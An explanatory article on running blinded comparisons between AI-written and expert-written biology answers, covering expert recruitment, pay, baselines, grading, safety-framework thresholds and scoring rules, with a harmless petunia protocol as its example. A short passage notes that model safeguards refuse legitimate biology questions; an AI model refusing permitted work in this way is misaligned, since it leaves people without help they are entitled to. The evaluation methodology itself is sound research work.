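# Blinded comparison of model-written and expert-written biology answers

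## What is a blinded comparison of model and expert answers?

In a blinded comparison of model and expert answers, specialists judge text by an AI language model alongside text by human specialists, without knowing which is which. Researchers use these comparisons to assess a model's advice in fields where most questions have no single correct wording. In biology, they usually compare long-form answers, which are free-text answers of a paragraph to several pages, such as laboratory protocols. The human specialists' answers to the same questions, or the scores of those answers, are the expert baseline.

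In *Long-Form Tasks*, which describes a testing method from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had models write instructions for a harmless task, making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new trait spread to other plants. A competent author first names the enzyme that the pesticide disables. The gene for a resistant version of that enzyme then has to go into the chloroplast, a small compartment of the plant cell with its own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen is unlikely to carry the altered gene to a neighbouring field. The rest of the instructions cover the right lab equipment, the order of the steps, and what to do when a step fails. Tasks of this kind often have many published protocols, and an expert chooses among them based on experience, cost and available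 equipment.

The institute scored only models' answers on this task, and Pencharz and colleagues remarked that a human expert baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. To make this a blinded comparison, an evaluator would commission a second set of instructions from a plant biologist, remove anything that identifies who wrote each set, and ask another plant biologist to judge both. The comparison is source-blind if nobody tells this grader whether a model or a person wrote an answer. In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads both answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over many questions. Alternatively, the grader scores each answer separately with a rubric, a written list of criteria for awarding points, and the evaluator compares the totals.

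### Why specialists have to do the grading

Two petunia protocols can differ in every sentence and both work, so they can't be graded by matching their words against an answer key. A rubric works better, but its writers have to foresee every sound approach. Pencharz and colleagues warn that a protocol will receive an undeservedly low score if it takes a valid route the rubric leaves out. Grading therefore requires someone who can tell a protocol that would work from one that merely reads well.

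Graders without that ability tend to judge answers by what they can see. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, to choose between pairs of answers to Reddit questions and explain each choice. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier study. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and the crowdworkers 6 times, while the crowdworkers were far more likely to choose based on conciseness and specific detail. The two groups judged answers to different questions, so the counts are only a rough guide.

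Expert grading is slow, and experts do not always agree. The experts in that study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Agreement among the three biologists was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute such disagreement to experts valuing different properties of an answer, rather than to error. One specialist's verdict on one pair of protocols is therefore weak evidence, however well qualified the specialist is.

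Multiple-choice tests avoid these costs because a computer can mark them in seconds, but models now score so high on most of them that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI companies. It found that on most of the public tests, models had gone from mostly below expert baselines in early 2023 to clearly above them, with close to perfect scores. In December 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk on the work of the biosecurity group SecureBio, described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated".

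A second problem would remain even if the questions were harder. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model offers little practical help, but that a high score is ambiguous. In one widely used test, the question writers planted errors in published protocols and had models find them. It is unclear how closely those errors resemble the ones people make at the bench, and a real user could look up the correct protocol. Short questions also leave out planning. Pencharz and colleagues expect a good answer to one of their long tasks to run to more than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about ten times the length of a conventional answer, and they estimate that a perfect one would take a human expert several hours. Laboratory workers also need some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by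 doing.

The largest public laboratory trial on this question supports the doubt, at least for the models of mid-2025. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a sequence of biology tasks at the bench, some with models and some with only the internet. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial, reports completion rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a difference well within chance. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own account, describes a considerable gap between what digital benchmarks had suggested and what models achieved in the laboratory. Long-form answers are also only text, so they do not close that gap, but they are closer to what a person at the bench would receive from a model.

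### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Three kinds of study can lead to the claim that a model is "better than experts," and only one of them is a blinded comparison like the one in the petunia example.

A source-blind comparison sets a model's text against a person's text. For example, *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) compared versions of the document in which scientists tell the US National Institutes of Health how they will store and share their data. The 21 participants rated plans by a GPT model, plans by a Llama model and human-written plans that the agency had provided, and they had to guess which were which. They rated the GPT plans significantly higher than the human ones and found no significant difference between the human and the Llama plans. These ratings compare the quality of the documents and don't show whether a scientist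 would write a better plan with a model's help.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. To measure it, researchers have one group, or arm, work with a model and another with existing resources, and graders score what each group produces. People write all the answers, and the grading is arm-blind if graders are not told whether an answer's author had help from a model. Pencharz and colleagues call uplift studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but also slow and expensive, since participants sometimes get weeks for a task.

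In one study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 54% in the model group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of computer-based problems. A model's uplift can be lower or higher than the quality of its text suggests. A model might write superb protocols that beginners do not know how to request or follow, and a middling model might still help people who start from nothing.

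The remaining design compares a model's score on a test with the average score of experts on the same test. Nobody needs to compare two answers directly, and if software does the marking, nobody needs to read the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute uses this design for a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Its experts averaged 38%, and by 2025 the best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%, which puts them at about 61%. The 60% is the relative difference between the two scores, not the share of head-to-head comparisons the model won, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

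### Choices that fix what a result means

The result of a source-blind comparison depends on decisions that a headline figure doesn't show, starting with who wrote the human answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the judges were experts, but the human authors were Reddit users whose answers had attracted many votes. The judges preferred the answers of GPT-3, a model that was already old when the study appeared, in 61.8% of comparisons on average across the seven fields and in 53.3% of those in biology. That result concerns popular explanations for lay readers, so it doesn't show that the model outperformed biologists. The UK AI Security Institute's baseline came from people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", a group that could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy. For the petunia task, a specialist who transforms chloroplasts every month and a biologist who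 last did so as a student would give different baselines.

Expert baselines can also be low in absolute terms, so a model could beat the expert average and still get most questions wrong. Ho and Berg cite a troubleshooting test on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

The comparison also depends on the conditions under which the experts worked. An expert with a free afternoon, a library and a fee that rewards care will write a better protocol than one with half an hour and a flat rate. Access to tools matters as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the available expert baselines came from experts who had the internet but no model. That is a sensible baseline for measuring what models add, but it is less representative of how experts work in 2026.

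Evaluators also decide whether to keep headings, bullet points and references or reduce both answers to plain text, whether to equalise the answers' length, and whether to let graders look things up. These choices affect how much graders can infer about the author and how much effort it takes to catch a false statement.

Finally, the wording of the question affects the verdict. Graders asked "Which answer is better?" can apply whatever standard they like, and in the study by Xu and colleagues, the most common deciding factor for both experts and crowdworkers was how easy an answer was to understand. Graders who are instead asked "Which protocol is more likely to yield a resistant petunia?" have to predict a laboratory result, so they might well choose a clumsy but correct protocol. Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the single overall verdict with separate judgments of properties such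 as factuality and completeness.

Readers can weigh these choices only if evaluators publish them, and they often don't. Ho and Berg give an example from an uplift trial by the AI developer Anthropic. The internet-only group scored 25%, and the company set its level of concern at five times that score, which taken literally is 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations to address such omissions, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

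### How safety frameworks use biology evaluations

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from AI developers' safety frameworks, which state what model capabilities would require a company to add protections. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower biology threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop something new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its lower threshold High and its higher one Critical.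 A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or can complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) revised its novel-weapons threshold in May, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

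The lower thresholds concern how much a model helps people with little training, which comparing a model's text with an expert's does not directly measure. Anthropic's higher threshold is closer to what such a comparison measures, because it depends on whether a model can replace an expert. Companies have used biology evaluations mainly to show that a model has not reached a threshold. When Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. Ho and Berg found the evidence for such a danger weak but thought the decision largely justified.

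## How are the expert answers commissioned?

Evaluators usually have to pay for the human answers because nobody has written answers to their questions. For the petunia task, they would have to find plant biologists and check that the biologists know how to transform chloroplasts. They would also have to set a deadline and a fee, and decide which tools the biologists may use and how much detail to ask for. If several biologists send in protocols, the evaluators must also decide whether to compare the model's protocol with all of them or only with the best. A poor choice at any of these steps lowers the expert baseline and makes the same model look better.

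Several research groups have described how they obtained expert answers, mostly for tests that score experts and models separately. Commissioning answers for a pairwise comparison involves much the same work.

### Recruiting and matching specialists

Evaluators find experts through professional contacts, conferences and freelance platforms. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems, SecureBio sent emails and talked to dozens of virologists at the annual meeting of their American professional society. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six.

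Other groups set stricter requirements for their experts. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on three computer-based molecular biology tasks. Its experts needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming, and the team checked their résumés. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) recruited 11 researchers for a test of computational protein design, after checking both résumés and publications.

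Liu and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed meaning for "expert" and that different kinds of expert would score differently. In the protein design test, a headline figure would count all 11 researchers as experts, but only seven had hands-on experience with the relevant software. On a task that involved running one of these programs, those seven averaged 0.94 out of 1 and the other four averaged 0.72. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance, although the experienced group also did better on the other two tasks.

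Matching experts to questions can matter as much as their qualifications. SecureBio gave each virologist questions on methods they had named as an area of expertise. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, used a baseline group separate from the experts who had helped build the test. It assigned each person in the group to tasks in their own subfield. About 74% of the group had doctorates, and 8% had only a bachelor's degree.

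Experts' accounts of their own skills need some checking. On one protein design task, the four less experienced researchers rated their success at 4.2 out of 5 and the seven experienced ones rated theirs at 3.6, although the experienced group scored higher. For the petunia task, an evaluator would do better to ask applicants for a paper or laboratory record showing recent chloroplast work than to rely on a ticked box.

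### Time, pay and permitted tools

Time limits vary widely. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the baseline experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices using models outscored them on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. Half an hour may be enough for a short troubleshooting question, but it is only enough to outline an answer to the long tasks that Pencharz and colleagues describe.

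For the planning task in the protein design test, Cai and colleagues gave their experts one hour to write a step-by-step plan for an entire design project. The rubric had six criteria for the necessary steps and seven for useful technical details. Many experts ran short of time and left the details out, so the team compared people and models only on the necessary steps. The experts averaged 0.55, and the three best models scored between 0.88 and 0.92. Cai and colleagues conclude that models can write more comprehensive plans than experts "under time constraints". That qualification is essential because nobody knows how the experts would have done with a full day.

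Pay affects how much of the available time people use and how carefully they check their work. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each finished task, provided they made a reasonable effort, and allowed up to five hours. An expert who used the full time earned $40 an hour, with no extra pay for a better answer. The experts' mean scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised the later scores, because some experts would have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers.

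Evaluators can also use the fee to reward quality. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, includes an invented example of a well-run baseline in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses of $50 to $200 for high scores. Evaluators can do the same for long-form answers by paying the bonus after grading.

Most evaluators let experts search the internet but forbid them to use AI. They have to enforce the ban, because if an expert pastes in a model's answer, the evaluation no longer compares a model with an expert. Liu and colleagues used a freelance platform that takes screenshots of people at work, and compared the submissions with text models had produced for the same tasks. Cai and colleagues had participants install browser extensions that block AI-generated search results, and logged activity on the cloud computers they provided.

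Rules about other tools can unintentionally handicap experts. Liu and colleagues set their three tasks as programming problems because that suited the models, but they acknowledge that a biologist would normally do two of them with a dedicated design program or by hand. Some experts made coding errors despite their experience with Python, and the team corrected simple mistakes such as wrong indentation before scoring. Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies let people use their usual tools, even if these differ from the models' tools.

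Test conditions often also prevent experts from consulting colleagues. The experts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* could use anything except language models and other people. But the virologist who wrote SecureBio's account describes asking several colleagues for advice as a normal part of solving a problem in the laboratory. A specialist working alone is easier to define and cheaper to hire than a laboratory group, but probably gives weaker answers.

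### Instructions on detail and selection among answers

Experts and models may read the same instructions and still differ on how much to write. A specialist writing for other specialists leaves out what those readers already know, while a model tends to spell everything out. In the protein design test, people and models received essentially the same instructions, which asked for a detailed plan that named the tools, steps and checks. The seven experienced researchers rated their success on this task at 4.1 out of 5 but averaged only 0.58 on the rubric's necessary steps. They may have thought their plans were complete enough for a competent reader.

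An evaluator can make the answers easier to compare by telling the expert who the reader is and how long the answer should be. For the petunia task, the instructions might ask for about 2,000 words addressed to a plant biologist who has never transformed chloroplasts, with quantities, controls and advice on what to do if a step fails. The model should receive the same instructions. Without them, a grader may be comparing two interpretations of the question, and the longer answer will contain more material that can earn points.

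When the answers arrive, the evaluator has to decide which ones to keep. Liu and colleagues excluded two incomplete submissions, which is hard to object to. But if the evaluator keeps only answers that pass review by other specialists, the model is compared with reviewed work rather than a typical first attempt. Evaluators already select test questions this way. SecureBio started with more than 500 questions from 68 virologists and kept 322 after review, editing and trials with non-experts. Applying similar scrutiny to answers would give a much stronger baseline than accepting every answer submitted on time.

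### OpenAI's 2024 study as a source of expert answers

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes in unusual detail how expert answers were commissioned. It was an uplift study, but half of its participants wrote answers without a model, and an evaluator could in principle use such answers as an expert baseline.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to only the internet and the other half access to the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. All 100 people completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.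 The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around different processes and organisms so that nobody's five answers would form a usable plan.

Participants were vetted much more strictly than in the other studies because of the subject matter. They had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check, sign a confidentiality agreement, and complete training on research that could be misused. They worked in live, proctored sessions of up to five hours. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones, where a proctor watched their screens. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes on average. The median participant finished everything in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

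Gryphon Scientific also wrote the rubrics, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 separately for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the practical details needed to carry them out. Anyone who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because the omission would have stopped the work. A virologist with more than ten years' experience in threat assessment scored the answers, a second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again. The grading was blind to which study group each answer came from.

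Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, although a test of total accuracy alone would have reached significance. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. Innovation scores were low throughout, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the method is still worth learning from.

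The 25 experts without GPT-4 each completed five tasks, for a total of about 125 answers. These answers would have some strengths as an expert baseline. OpenAI knew who wrote them and roughly how long each took, and proctoring made secret help from a model unlikely. Graders could also have scored a model's own answers with the same rubrics.

The answers would still make a fairly weak baseline. Every expert did all five tasks, which covered different processes and organisms, so most must have worked outside their specialism for much of the session. They also spent less than half an hour on questions that a specialist could have worked on for a day. The median expert left about two of the five allotted hours unused, so the time limit was not the main reason. People probably stopped when an answer seemed good enough, and OpenAI noted that experts do not always write down every relevant detail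 they find. A longer session would therefore have helped less than a bonus for quality or clearer instructions on how much detail to include.

Very few participants in either group scored 9 or 10 on any task except the one about ideas. A model that beat the unaided experts' answers in a source-blind comparison would have outperformed a qualified biologist's half-hour of research, but not necessarily a protocol written by someone who does the procedure for a living.

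The students' answers would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI found that the group was more educated and experienced than it had planned, with a median age of 25, and declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing students with experts.

### Averages, percentiles and the best of several

After scoring the experts' answers, the evaluator must choose which score the model has to beat. The virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test averaged 22.1%, the troubleshooting score that Ho and Berg cite. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about one and a half times the experts' average, but outperformed only 75% of them.

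The average is low partly because SecureBio's answer keys represent agreement among a few virologists, while the baseline experts worked individually. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that single specialists are worse than expected at identifying the consensus among specialists, and that models are good at it because they have learned from the whole field's writing. A committee of virologists would presumably have scored well over 22.1%, but would have cost several times as much per question.

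OpenAI has used a higher standard for some tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the company's freely downloadable model, gpt-oss, could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, they compared the model with the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 54%. For a new set of 52 troubleshooting questions, they recruited 12 experts with PhDs and again used the 80th percentile.

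The same study also uses other kinds of expert baseline. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues took the experts' most common answer to each question, and these answers scored 80%. For long-form questions built with Gryphon Scientific, they give an "approximate" expert baseline of 20%, but in describing the test they don't give the number of experts or the time they had. After the harmful training, gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on the long-form questions but below the one for finding errors in protocols. The difference in baselines may not explain that contrast, because the tests also differ in content, but a reader who sees only "expert baseline" beside each result would assume that both are the same kind of standard.

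An invented example shows the effect of this choice alone. Suppose that experts' scores on a ten-point scale follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the model always scores 6. The model then beats a randomly chosen expert about 74.8% of the time. If the experts' scores are independent, the probability that it beats the best of five is 0.748⁵, or about 23%. The expert at the 80th percentile scores 5 + 0.84 × 1.5, or about 6.3, so the model scores slightly below that baseline.

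To see the effect poor conditions can have in the same calculation, suppose that a short deadline and a flat fee lower every expert's score by one point, so that the mean falls to 4 and nothing else changes.

| What the model's score of 6 has to beat | Experts at their best (mean 5) | Experts who lose one point each (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A random expert | Wins 75% of the time | Wins 91% of the time |
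| The best of three experts | Wins 42% of the time | Wins 75% of the time |
| The best of five experts | Wins 23% of the time | Wins 62% of the time |
| The 80th-percentile expert | Loses, 6 to 6.3 | Wins, 6 to 5.3 |

The model is equally good in every cell of the table. When the experts are at their best, an evaluator could truthfully report either that the model beats most specialists or that it usually loses to the best of a small group. When the experts work under the poorer conditions, the model also wins most comparisons with the best of five and passes the 80th-percentile standard, so a strict selection rule does not make up for careless commissioning.

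Real scores are less regular than a normal distribution. On one of the DNA design tasks in *ABC-Bench*, the model Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.44, twice the experts' mean of 0.22, but ranked only at the 69th percentile. Four of the 13 experts did at least as well as the model, so the other nine must have averaged about 0.12 or less. Comparing only the means would hide how well those four did.

Percentiles from small groups are also imprecise. Among 12 experts, the 80th percentile lies near the third-best score, so one exceptional or careless participant can move the standard. Liu and colleagues point out that their percentiles can take only a few values, such as the 58th and 92nd, because they had so few experts. When the standard is the best of several long-form answers, graders have to pick that answer, and the moderate agreement among the biologists in the study by Xu and colleagues suggests that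 they will sometimes choose wrongly. In the invented example, the model's win rate against the supposed best of five would then be between 23% and 75%.

These standards are also becoming less useful as models improve. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert on the group's question-and-answer tests, so no percentile of those experts' scores could distinguish it from a better model. An evaluator can still raise the standard by giving specialists more time, better tools or colleagues to work with.

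### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part and what qualified them. For an expert baseline, they must also name the fields of expertise and give the participants' education or professional experience. To get full credit, developers must describe how they recruited participants, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group.

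Developers must also report the experts' scores, the time limit and the resources the experts could use. For full credit, they must add a measure of statistical uncertainty and describe any differences between the human and model versions of the test. They must also say how they motivated participants to do well and how long participants spent on a typical question. If participants showed poor motivation or ignored the instructions, developers must disclose that.

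McCaslin and colleagues justify these requirements by comparing experts with models. Developers know that a poorly prompted model can score below its ability, and the same is true of experts who lack time, tools or a reason to try. An artificially low expert baseline can make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why. Cost, legal restrictions and safety are acceptable reasons, and so is evidence that weaker models already score far above experts. The developer must then offer another way to interpret the result, such as convening a panel of specialists who agree in advance on which scores would worry them.

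McCaslin and colleagues refer developers to the 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which is also the source of several of their own points. Ideally, researchers should calculate how many participants they need before they start, because small samples give noisy baselines. They should adapt material written for models so that people can use it, and should say so if they shortened the test to save money. Where possible, the time limit should resemble the conditions under which a malicious user would work. Such a limit can keep experts from doing their best work, so a developer has to decide whether the baseline should represent that best work or the malicious user's conditions.

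STREAM deals with benchmarks in general, and none of its criteria specifically covers how much detail the experts were asked to provide or whether someone selected the best answers. A developer could satisfy the section on baselines without reporting either. Both matter for long-form answers, so evaluators who run pairwise comparisons would need to add them.

Developers' reports from spring 2025 predate the STREAM standard and fell well short of it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the test of finding errors in protocols. It met 8 of 22 for the long-form biological questions.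 Eight criteria were fully met in at least one report, while seven were unmet in all three.

The Gemini report showed that the new model improved on earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores, so readers could not tell whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

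Reusing expert scores from another study can make the comparison unfair. Reed and colleagues note that the virologists took a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which they had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to choose only one answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, so comparing its 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would greatly exaggerate its lead.

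### When a strong baseline is worth its cost

Strong baselines are expensive, and fees are only part of the cost. The experts in *ABC-Bench* spent 175 hours on three tasks. The team scored 34 submissions, which come to $6,800 at $200 each. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which would cost as much as $24,000 before bonuses. Long-form answers raise the cost further. If an evaluation has 50 questions and each answer takes four hours at $200 an hour, one expert answer per question costs $40,000, and five per question cost $200,000.

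Dangerous subject matter adds to the cost. OpenAI attributes most of its study's cost to security and to the number of participants and hours a thorough test needs. It also limited the sample because each repetition would expose more people to information about biological threats. Harmless substitutes such as the petunia task avoid much of this cost and let an evaluator hire from a larger pool of specialists.

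Evaluators can reuse the expert answers they buy. A good protocol from a plant biologist can be compared with the answers of one model after another, as long as nobody publishes it where developers might collect it as training data. Only the grading has to be repeated. Five careful answers to each question might be too expensive for a one-off study, but an institute that tests every major model could spread the cost over several years.

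Evaluators can start with a modest baseline of expert answers and commission a stronger one only for models that beat it. If a model loses to answers that biologists wrote in half an hour, it would almost certainly lose to their best work, so the evaluator can stop there. If the model wins, the result is ambiguous because the experts may have lacked time or motivation, and better answers are then worth paying for.

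A very strong baseline can mislead in the opposite direction. In the invented example, the model loses to the best of five experts 77% of the time, and a developer could cite that figure to argue that it is not yet at expert level, even though it gives a better answer than three out of four specialists. An evaluator who has commissioned five answers to a question can avoid this problem by comparing the model with each of them and reporting its win rate against a typical expert as well as against the best. The extra comparisons take more of the graders' time but require no further expert answers.

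## How is a comparison run and turned into a score?

A grader compares a model's protocol with an expert's, and the evaluator records the verdict as a win, a loss or a tie for the model. The evaluator then combines hundreds of these verdicts into one score. Different rules for combining the same verdicts can change that score by more than ten points.

### From two protocols to a verdict

For the petunia task, the evaluator first removes anything that identifies the author of either protocol, such as the biologist's laboratory, the file's properties, or a sentence in which the model calls itself an AI. The evaluator then puts both protocols into the same template. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models with experienced professionals on computer-based tasks from 44 occupations. They removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, and they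 acknowledge that graders may have guessed some of the sources. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok's answers occasionally contained the name Grok. An evaluator can also rewrite both answers in one style, though this may change their content.

The grader then sees the two protocols in random order, because some judges favour a position regardless of content. In *Sage* (2026), a study of translating mathematics into computer-checkable form, a judge assesses every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. A human expert would remember the first reading, so it makes more sense to show each order to half of the graders.

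The grader should be someone who wrote neither protocol. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, had 16 scientists compare models' answers to questions about the research literature with answers by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. Twelve of the 16 had also written answers, so the team made sure that nobody judged answers to their own questions. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and found that the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A biologist who wrote one of the petunia protocols would recognise it at once, and one who uses the same method might also favour it.

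The grader reads both protocols and judges them on each dimension the evaluator has chosen. Asai and colleagues' graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, then picked the better answer or called a tie. In *ActReview* (2026), which tests AI-written peer reviews, graders instead choose a winner or a tie on every dimension. Xu and colleagues' experts had to pick an answer but could mark the decision as difficult, which records a slight preference that would be lost in a tie.

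Finally, the grader writes down the reasons for their judgment. Patwardhan and colleagues used such notes to work out why models lost to professionals. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. This difference matters for a laboratory protocol because skipping a control might ruin the experiment, whereas a badly formatted table would not.

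The time graders spend varies widely. Asai and colleagues' experts took about five minutes for each pair, while those in *GDPval* took more than an hour. Five minutes is enough to see how much an answer covers, but probably not to check whether each step would work.

Biologists who judge the same pair will sometimes disagree. In *GDPval*, agreement between two graders was 71%, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Two graders who picked the better answer by coin toss would score 50%. Bao and colleagues found that reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two submissions was better only 61% of the time.

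In *ActReview*, two graders judge each comparison and the evaluators average their scores. Majority voting gives a different result. If each of three graders independently prefers the model 60% of the time, averaging their votes gives a win rate of 60%, but the majority favours the model in about 65% of pairs. McCaslin and colleagues warn that majority voting can also suppress legitimate dissent. In their invented example of good practice, three source-blind graders discuss any disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the answer if they cannot reach consensus, which removes 7% of the answers. Dropping contested answers makes the graders look more united than they were. STREAM therefore asks developers to report whether grading was blinded, how many people graded each item, how disagreements were settled and how closely the graders agreed.

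### Refusals and unfinished answers

Some pairs can't be compared fairly because the model refuses to answer or the expert runs out of time. Refusals are a particular problem in biology, where models' safeguards can block legitimate questions along with dangerous ones.

Graders who see a refusal usually mark it down. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public choose between two anonymous models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, tied 41% and lost 51%. Against ordinary answers they won only 4%. In a comparison with experts, a refusal also breaks the blinding, because a biologist paid to answer would not refuse. It is better to handle refusals by a fixed rule than to show them to graders.

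Evaluators usually count a refusal as a loss or leave the question out. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate software and other environments, counts refusals as failures because a simulator that declines to respond is useless. It also reports scores that exclude refusals, which are 44.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 refused 369 more requests, so the gap widens when refusals count as failures.

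A comparison also needs a rule for unfinished human answers. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) excluded eight participants who did not finish in time, under a preregistered rule. Excluding slow participants raises the expert baseline if they also tend to be weaker. Counting their unfinished answers as losses lowers the baseline and may penalize experts for a deadline that was too short.

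The rules can matter a lot, as in this invented example with 100 questions and no ties. The model refuses 20 questions, the expert does not finish another 10, and the model wins 42 of the remaining 70.

| Rule | Model's wins | Comparisons counted | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out refusals and unfinished answers | 42 | 70 | 60% |
| Count refusals as losses, leave out unfinished answers | 42 | 90 | 47% |
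| Leave out refusals, count unfinished answers as wins for the model | 52 | 80 | 65% |
| Count refusals as losses and unfinished answers as wins for the model | 52 | 100 | 52% |

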